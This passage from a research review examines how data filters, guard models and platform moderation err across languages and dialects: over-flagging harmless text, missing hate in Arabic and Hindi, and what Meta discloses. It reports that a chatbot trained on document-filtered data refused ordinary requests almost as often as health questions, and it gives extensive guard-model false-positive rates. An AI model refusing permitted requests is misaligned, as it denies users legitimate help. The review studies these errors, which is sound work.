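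Shilov and colleagues show that the damage can grow quickly when a filter is too broad. They trained models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A narrow filter dropped only biology articles, and a broad one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For each filter, the table gives the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could have done without and still matched the filtered model, so a higher number means the filter removed more knowledge.

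| Knowledge tested | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% |

The broad filter removed hardly any more biology but did far more damage to the related sciences. Both filtered models were better than the unfiltered one on culture, geography and history, because the team trained all models for equally long and these subjects made up more of the filtered models' training. The broad filter would have looked better on a benchmark of general knowledge, even though it did more damage.

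O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents they removed. When they used the classifier, they added back documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, to keep the share of science about the same. A developer can do this in English, but a small language may have no spare science pages.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology, because their models were too small to test meaningfully for weapons knowledge.

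For comparison, Rathi and Radford also built a document classifier, which flagged 18% of the pages in an educational web corpus. Only half of the tokens in those pages were medical, and they count the other half as false positives. Precision by document can differ from this token-level figure, because a page that is half about diabetes and half about cooking may be a correct flag even though the filter discards the recipes too. Document filtering also misses some medical text. Medical tokens made up more than a tenth of the text in 37% of all pages, so a filter that flagged only 18% must have kept at least half of those pages.

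The researchers identified medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to flag medical tokens throughout the corpus. When training the language model, they either kept the flagged tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

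At settings that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens with blanks reduced medical knowledge as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000. For document filtering, the factor was about 30.

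The advantage is less clear in the results of Glarou and Jaggi, who also tested token filtering. In their largest model, token filtering raised the loss by 3.04 on medical questions and 1.01 on biology questions. The increase for biology was therefore about a third of the increase for medicine, as it was with document filtering. The two filters aren't directly comparable, because the token filter removed much more medical knowledge than the document filter did, and the damage to biology may not grow in proportion.

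Filtering documents out of the pretraining data can also cause false positives later, when the chatbot refuses ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford trained their finished models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, while the models trained on token-filtered data rarely refused them. The effect was smaller when they trained the models to give a single refusal signal instead of a written refusal.

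Token filtering needs labels for individual words, which few languages have, but Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents was only slightly worse. They also found that a poor classifier can still filter effectively if the developer sets a very low threshold, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. Learning from the remaining text is much harder in a language with little text, and even in their experiments the lower thresholds reduced performance on harmless text.

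### Simulating the errors

Nobody knows a filter's true error rates on a real corpus, so Shilov and colleagues built a small corpus where they could set the rates themselves. They took simple children's stories in English, had a language model translate them into Spanish, and trained small models on both. The Spanish stories represented dangerous knowledge and the English stories represented everything else. They varied a simulated filter's recall on the Spanish stories and its false positive rate on the English ones.

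They used this to compare filtering with a method of their own, which trains on the flagged text but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters. Deleting those parameters afterwards removes the knowledge. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. Their own method was less sensitive to missed text. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, went unflagged, the model learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. Only a filter with perfect recall could match it at removing Spanish, but models trained with their method usually learned English less well than models trained on filtered text.

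The experiment doesn't measure how well filters work in Spanish, because Spanish was the material to remove and the researchers chose the error rates. It also probably understates the harm that false positives do in practice. The simulated filter discarded English stories at random, so plenty of similar stories remained. Real filters make related mistakes, such as repeatedly removing news about Covid, and can remove most of a corpus's text on a subject. Random misses are unrealistic too. A filter that catches 98% of English target pages could have high overall recall even if it misses every target page in Hausa.

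### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Developers have published system cards since then. In documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, from the data for its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies avoid describing their pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

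Anthropic has also worked on an alternative to filtering called GRAM, which could let a developer control who has access to dangerous knowledge, but has not used it in any Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be so bound up with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly.

Developers have good reason not to publish the text that these filters remove, because some of it may be dangerous when collected in one place. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered data as a precaution, even though its subject was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. But developers could publish the removal rate, precision and estimated recall for each language without releasing any of the documents.

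## How do moderation classifiers and guard models err across languages?

Researchers have tested moderation systems in many more languages than they have tested filters for dangerous knowledge. In the most detailed comparison, Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. Their results suggest why errors are mostly false positives in one language and mostly missed abuse in another.

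### Five systems in eleven languages

The sentences came from HateCheck, an English test suite from 2021, and its 2022 extension to ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked them. The harmful sentences, about 140 per language, were implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swear words or open insults. The harmless ones, roughly 900 per language, were contrast cases, which are worded like hateful text. These include quotations of hate in order to condemn it, neutral mentions of a minority, and swearing that attacks nobody.

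The team tested these systems:

- HurtLex, a word list for more than fifty languages, translated semi-automatically from an Italian source;
- a toxicity classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, with a threshold of 0.5;
- Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard in two sizes, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters;
- PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters whose 17 training languages include all eleven in the test.

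Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless contrast cases that the system flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate that it missed. If a system flagged sentences at random, its two numbers would add up to about 100.

| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
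| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
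| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

No system kept both error rates below 20% in any language. The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a system would flag ordinary posts.

### Native speakers as the standard

A system can have high error rates because it can't tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, or because its threshold is too high or too low. To separate these causes, the team calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The threshold doesn't affect the AUC, and random guessing gives 0.5.

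For people, the equivalent is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences an annotator labels correctly and the share of harmless sentences they label correctly. The annotators had labelled the same sentences when the test suites were made.

| Language | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
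| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
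| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The systems fell reliably short of native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, and three of the four exceptions are in French. French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases hateful. Their balanced accuracy of 0.70 implies they recognised about 95% of the implicit hate, so their errors were much like PolyGuard's. Either they used a broader definition of hate than the test does, or many of the French contrast cases are poor examples of harmless text.

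The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck includes only sentences for which most annotators agreed with the intended label. Leaving English out hardly changes the result, since the systems still fell short in 46 of the remaining 50 combinations.

### A word list's errors depend on its coverage

How well the HurtLex word list covers a language largely determines whether its speakers lose harmless posts or go unprotected from hateful ones. The list flagged harmless sentences most often in English and Mandarin, where its coverage was best. In Arabic, it flagged 4% of the harmless sentences and none of the hateful ones. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the rates of flagging harmless sentences and missing hateful ones was −0.91.

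Better coverage didn't make the list more accurate. In English, it flagged 53% of the harmless sentences but only 39% of the hateful ones, which is worse than guessing. Most of the hateful sentences it flagged contained a word for a group, such as "gay" or "black", and the same words caused many of its false positives.

The team had removed very common words such as "people" from the list. With those words put back, the list caught 54% of the English hate but also flagged 70% of the harmless sentences. Adding words to a list like this one mostly replaces missed harm with false positives.

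### One threshold, different errors

The classifier's scores are not comparable across languages. A typical harmless sentence scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, the classifier missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese.

Setting a separate threshold for each language could make error rates more similar across languages. But with an AUC of 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, any threshold that catches most of the hateful sentences will also flag a large share of the harmless ones.

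Operators also cannot tell from a list of supported languages which kind of error to expect. The classifier's documentation does not name Dutch, Polish or Portuguese among its training languages. The classifier flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Dutch and Polish than in any other language, but its share for Portuguese was one of the largest.

### Larger guard models leave two languages behind

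The small Qwen3Guard model flagged between 40% and 50% of the harmless sentences in every language except Hindi. It flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quote or mention hate to oppose it. The share of implicit hate it missed varied much more across languages, at 15% in English, 42% in Polish and 72% in Hindi.

In nine languages, the two larger guard models separated hateful sentences from harmless ones much better than the small model did, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it did not rise at all. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest AUC therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

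On Arabic text, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged fewer harmless sentences than the small one (29% versus 43%) but missed more hate speech (63% versus 50%). Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that averages across languages can hide failures in individual languages. They report almost identical average F1 scores on multilingual prompts for NVIDIA's guard model and Qwen3Guard, 0.854 and 0.853.

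Sabadin and colleagues describe Arabic as a language in which PolyGuard both misses hate and flags harmless text. PolyGuard missed 16% of the Arabic hate, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi, and the differences between languages are too large to be chance. It also flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. But that was only 12.3 percentage points above its lowest rate, and the paper's permutation test gives an expected gap of 12.6 points if PolyGuard treated all languages equally. PolyGuard flags far too many harmless sentences in Arabic, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so more there than in other languages.

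The experiment does not explain why Arabic is so difficult for these models. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so training on a language is evidently not enough to remove the difficulty.

### How a badly served language can look well treated

The test suite's Hindi is in Latin letters, which people often use for Hindi in informal messages. HurtLex contains Hindi words only in Devanagari, the standard script, so it matched nothing and had a false positive rate of zero in Hindi, the lowest of any language.

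The guard models showed the same pattern, but less extremely. All three flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. Four of the five systems had their lowest false positive rate in Hindi, but those four also missed between 40% and 100% of the implicit hate in Hindi, and each missed at least as much there as in any other language. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would conclude that these four systems treated Hindi speakers best.

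The sentences were readable. Native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92 on them, and the classifier missed only 19% of the hate. The classifier was the only system that did not have its lowest false positive rate in Hindi, and its AUC of 0.64 was higher than any guard model's. Sabadin and colleagues therefore warn platforms that few flags in a poorly supported language do not mean there is little abuse in it.

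### How far the experiment can be trusted

Developers built the guard models to classify requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but this test gave them single hateful statements. PolyGuard, for example, received each sentence as a user's request with an empty reply. A model trained to detect dangerous requests might reasonably label a quotation of hate speech differently than a social media moderator would. This could explain some of the high error rates, but it less obviously explains the poor results in Arabic and Hindi, since the task was the same in all eleven languages.

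The test sentences also come from templates, with only about 20 for implicit hate in each language. The suites cover the same kinds of cases in every language but are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder sentences. None of the eleven languages is low-resource by the paper's standard, and the differences could be larger in those that are.

All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is an adviser. The company would benefit if buyers came to distrust systems that rely on vocabulary. The authors disclosed these ties, tested no Tuteliq product, and released their code and each system's outputs so others can check the numbers. The experiment shows that five existing systems perform poorly, but it doesn't test whether a system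 designed to recognise behaviour would do better.

### What happens on real prompts

Difficult sentences are far more common in test suites than in ordinary traffic. In their paper on Bielik Guard, a pair of small Polish safety classifiers, Wróbel and colleagues compared several systems on 3,000 random prompts from users of Polish chatbots. Two annotators judged every prompt that at least one system had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. They judged each system by its own safety policy. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

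| System | Flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.65% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75.28% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (Polish) | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.36% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.82% |

More than 90% of the smallest Llama Guard model's flags were wrong under its own policy. The multilingual models flagged more prompts but did not catch more harm. Qwen3Guard and the smaller Bielik Guard each made 66 correct flags, but Qwen3Guard made 27 times as many wrong ones. Their policies differ, so they may not have correctly flagged the same 66 prompts.

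Recall is unknown for every system, because nobody read the prompts that all of them let through. The paper's "false positive rate" of 16.5% for the smallest Llama Guard is slightly too low, because it is the number of wrong flags divided by all 3,000 prompts instead of by only the harmless ones. If 3% of the prompts were harmful, the true rate would be about 17%.

Wróbel and colleagues attribute the low precision of the multilingual models to poor calibration on Polish. That is plausible, but they tested no other language. When only 2% of prompts are harmful, a filter that wrongly flags 17% of the harmless ones can't have a precision above 11% in any language, even if it catches every harmful one. Running the same models on random English prompts would show whether Polish speakers fare worse.

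Bielik Guard also had the advantage of training data that included prompts from Polish chatbot users. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, usually with seven or eight people per text. The developers trained the model to predict the share of volunteers who considered a text harmful, which preserves their disagreements.

Raising precision also lowered recall. An earlier version had flagged too many prompts about crime, so the developers corrected its threshold. On the 3,000 prompts, the correction removed 17 wrong flags and 8 correct ones. On a separate set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime, the smaller model's recall fell from 70% to 56%, a loss that precision figures alone would not show.

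### Low false positive rates on harmless look-alikes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, tested eleven guard models and moderation tools on requests in twelve languages, with separate sets for French in France and in Canada. They used language models to extract rules from 17 AI laws, draft laws and policy documents, and then to write requests directly in each language, some breaking and some respecting each rule. For a harder set, they disguised the harmful requests as routine professional enquiries and paired them with harmless requests that mention forbidden practices.

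The table gives results for all the languages together.

| System | Plain requests: harmful caught | Plain requests: harmless flagged | Disguised requests: harmful caught | Disguised requests: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% | 47% | 45% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
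| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 1B flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often, so it was no better than guessing. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged almost nothing, so its false positive rate rounded to 0%. Many of the rules concern matters that ordinary moderation policies don't cover, such as human oversight or the labelling of AI-generated content, so much of what the tools missed may have been acceptable under their own policies. Gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because it was given the relevant rule with each request.

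Zhao and colleagues combine the languages in these false positive rates, so the rates don't show which speakers a system treats worst. They do give F1 scores by language for BabelGuard, their own guard model. On the disguised requests, the scores range only from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese. But BabelGuard was trained on requests based on the same rules in all these languages, so results may be less even for other systems or policies.

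Language models also supplied the labels treated as correct, and individual human annotators agreed with those labels 82% of the time. A difference of a few points between two systems could therefore come from the labels.

### When the script itself looks harmful

Errors can also come from how developers extend an English guard model to other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful training prompts. The training data contained plenty of harmless English but little harmless text in other scripts, so the model learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. For example, it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

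The remedy was to pair every harmful prompt with a harmless one that shared its topic and much of its vocabulary, and to translate both. For example, a request for help making a poison gas might be paired with a prompt about the history of the gas's prohibition. The final training data covers 46 languages.

The two sides were hard to keep balanced because the translating models refused between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts in a typical language. One refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless prompt before the developers added a check for refusals in other languages.

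The developers tested two sizes of the finished model, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters:

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
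| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that the remedy only partly worked, since every group's false positive rate is well above the 4.3% for English, but that English rate comes from different benchmarks. In this table, the smaller model flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts, about the same share as in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script. So a non-Latin script no longer seems to raise the false positive rate in those languages. The problem remains in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where the smaller model flags about two thirds of harmless prompts.

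The Indic and Southeast Asian groups may each contain only one language. The published average across languages is consistent with a test set of 17 languages in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so the results may not cover Bengali or Vietnamese.

The developers' own figures undermine their claim that the high rates are partly due to a shortage of harmful training examples. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% in English. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the false positive rates there were only slightly higher than in English. Such a shortage would also be more likely to make a model miss harm than flag harmless text.

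Hindi speakers may get opposite errors depending on the script they use. HaloGuard's Hindi training data is in Devanagari, and the model flags far too much in what appears to be Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models on Hindi in Latin letters, and the models flagged less and missed more hate there than in any other language tested. The systems and tests differ, so confirming this would require testing one model on the same sentences in both scripts.

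### Dialects in image-generator prompts

Older toxicity scoring misjudged some groups of speakers even within a single language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a widely used scoring service rated the Twitter accounts of many American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a way of coping with hostility, and the service at the time could not recognise these insults as jokes.

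*Not Safe for All* provides newer evidence from filters that screen requests for images. The researchers had a language model rewrite 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones from standard American English into each of five other varieties of English. The table compares NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier, with OpenAI's moderation tool.

| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
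|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged more prompts in African American English than in standard English, both harmful and harmless, as it would with a lower threshold. One harmless description of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. In Chicano English, its false positive rate rose by 28 points while its recall rose by less than 5, so it was worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Jamaican English, it produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than in standard English.

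OpenAI's tool made the opposite error, missing harmful prompts. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in dialect than in the standard language, especially in Jamaican English. It caught 32% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24% in Bavarian. An operator who replaced NSFW-T with OpenAI's tool would avoid most of the false positives in Chicano English but let through many more harmful prompts in every variety.

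To test whether the filters were simply reacting to unfamiliar spelling, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard English prompts until a language model's numerical representation of each had shifted as far as the dialect version's. The errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the rise. Spelling explains more of the results for OpenAI's tool, where typing errors alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall lost in Jamaican English.

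No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Some contain phrases such as "comin' through da window" in the middle of technical instructions about lenses, a mix few people would write. So the filters may be reacting to a language model's stereotype of a dialect.

The researchers also trained classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T on different mixtures of dialect and standard English. When the classifiers were trained only on standard English, their false positive rates in a dialect and in standard English differed by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training prompts (about 40) were in dialect, the difference almost disappeared. This remedy would need little dialect data, but the test was easy. The harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, and the classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy, perhaps partly by learning to tell the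 collections apart. A harder test would use prompts written by dialect speakers, with harmful and harmless versions of the same request.

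## What do platforms disclose about moderation errors by language?

Researchers can run an open guard model on any sentences they like, but they can't test moderation on Facebook or TikTok this way because the platforms hold the removed posts, the classifiers' scores and the reviewers' decisions. Outsiders depend on what companies show to consultants they hire, what users and moderators tell interviewers, and what platforms must publish by law. Much of the detailed evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

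### Missed hate speech in Myanmar

In mid-2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar, and some of them were using it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, to assess the platform's effect on human rights there. For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR visited Myanmar twice, spoke to about 60 people, interviewed Facebook staff and reviewed documents. BSR kept editorial control. The assessment was not an audit, and its scope excluded how well Facebook carried out its policies.

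Most of the people consulted worried more about hate speech that stayed up than about harmless posts that came down. They thought Facebook's rules were mostly sound but poorly enforced. Some doubted that software could handle Burmese, because there was so little data to train it on. BSR recommended that Facebook publish a separate enforcement report for Myanmar.

Facebook reported in its reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63% of them proactively, up from 13% at the end of 2017. It had also hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. But most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in Zawgyi, a non-standard way of encoding the script, which made automatic detection harder.

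The 63% proactive share doesn't measure recall, which is the share of all hateful items that Facebook caught. If users posted 100,000 hateful items that quarter, Facebook caught at most 64% of them, and if they posted a million, it caught at most 6.4%. The proactive share would be 63% in both cases. It also doesn't show how many of the 64,000 items were harmless.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

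Fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, and many Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta to have an independent body check whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR did this between September 2021 and April 2022. It interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual cases, and analysed internal data on human and automated decisions about Arabic and Hebrew posts from the region.

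Meta made both kinds of error in both languages. However, BSR found that it wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and that it missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. The consultants found no sign that anyone at Meta intended to treat the groups differently. They did find unintentional bias, and named several likely causes:

- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it detected far more potential violations in Arabic.
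- The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common than others, and the classifiers had learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it.
- Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who knew the dialect.
- The number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days, and Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the preceding weeks.
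- Meta's policy on dangerous organisations reflects US terrorism law and carries heavy penalties. Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break the policy when they discussed their own government.

In one error, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor's employee added it to a blocklist. The employee was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, but people were widely using the hashtag for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem.

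BSR published no error rates, because the internal data did not meet its standard for publication. Nobody knew how common rule-breaking posts were in either country, and Meta had no measure of missed harm. The finding about Hebrew therefore rests on internal documents and interviews, while the finding about Arabic also draws on data about errors per user, which is different from a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much as Hebrew speakers during the fighting, they would lose twice as many harmless posts per user at the same false positive rate. The named causes make a real difference in accuracy likely, but the assessment can't show how large it was.

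### Four years of progress reports

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta reported on them until 2025. Meta (2023) said it had introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and now required its own expert teams to approve new blocklist terms. It considered a separate classifier for Arabic dialects, then decided to add software that recognises a post's dialect. Meta (2024) said it had narrowed its rule on dangerous organisations to ban "glorification" instead of "praise" and to allow more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements. According to Meta (2025), since November 2024 a new system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

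In its final update, Meta counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. Four of the 16 were things Meta was already doing before the assessment, and its earlier updates listed these four separately. Meta also defines "complete" to include partial implementation of what it promised.

These changes address several of the causes the consultants named, but none of the updates includes an error rate for Arabic or Hebrew. The consultants had asked Meta to assess how accurately it enforced the dangerous-organisations policy in Arabic. Meta answered that it already had a "robust accuracy program", but it published no results from that program. Meta expects the dialect system to reduce errors, but outsiders can't check whether the system has done so.

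Measurement may be weaker still in Hebrew. A press report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes internal documents indicating that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it measured accuracy in Hebrew with several systems, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Both accounts could be true if those checks didn't produce a precision figure. In an October 2024 joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society organisations still objected to excessive removal of posts about Palestine and to poor moderation of hostile speech in Hebrew.

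In 2025, Meta also ended its work on tracking how much hate speech targets each group, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. This measurement would have helped. The consultants had recommended it, and the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, on the slogan "From the River to the Sea", had urged Meta to carry it out.

### A false positive that the policy counts as correct

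The Arabic word "shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but it has several meanings. Until 2024, Meta removed every post that used the word to refer to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated every such use as praise. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

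Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word* reports that Meta asked the Board for help after its own attempts to revise the rule stalled. In March 2024, the Board found that the rule restricted expression disproportionately, because people also use the word in news reports, academic discussion and neutral commentary. It advised Meta to end the blanket ban. The advice was not binding, but Meta agreed to change its approach. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* says the company removes posts containing the word when they break another rule or contain a signal of violence, such as an image of a weapon. It says initial results suggest that this approach still catches the most potentially harmful content.

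Meta could not have found this problem by checking its decisions against its written policy. If a journalist called a dead militant "shaheed" and Meta removed the report, a reviewer would have marked the decision correct. With perfect enforcement, Meta's measured precision on these posts would have been 100%. To measure how much harmless speech a rule removes, an auditor has to ask native speakers to judge the posts without reference to the rule, or under a different one.

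### What users and moderators report

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, has studied moderation in four languages or groups of dialects with little training data. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. Local partner organisations distributed a survey to frequent social media users, who received ten dollars for taking part. CDT also interviewed moderators, company staff, creators and activists.

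| Language | Countries | People surveyed | Interviews | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 14 | 41% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 23 | 22% |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 17 | 58% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 15 | 42% |

The Quechua sample sizes follow from the totals of 562 people surveyed and 69 interviews.

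The difference between Tamil and Kiswahili is too large to be due to sampling chance, but it doesn't show that platforms make more mistakes in Tamil. The people surveyed were not a random sample of speakers, and different organisations recruited them. An organisation whose contacts are mostly political activists will find more people with removed posts. The percentages also include correct removals. Many Kiswahili speakers thought they had broken the rules, while about two thirds of the Tamil speakers with removed content thought the platform wanted to silence them.

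The Quechua figure is also hard to interpret because most Quechua speakers online also write in Spanish, and the survey doesn't show which language the removed posts were in. Some interviewees said they switched to Quechua to avoid moderation, and users reported more harassment when they posted in Quechua than in Spanish. Platforms may therefore remove very little in Quechua, harmful or harmless, even though 42% of the people surveyed had lost posts. *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) examines abuse of Quechua women using a 2024–25 survey and interviews from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation.

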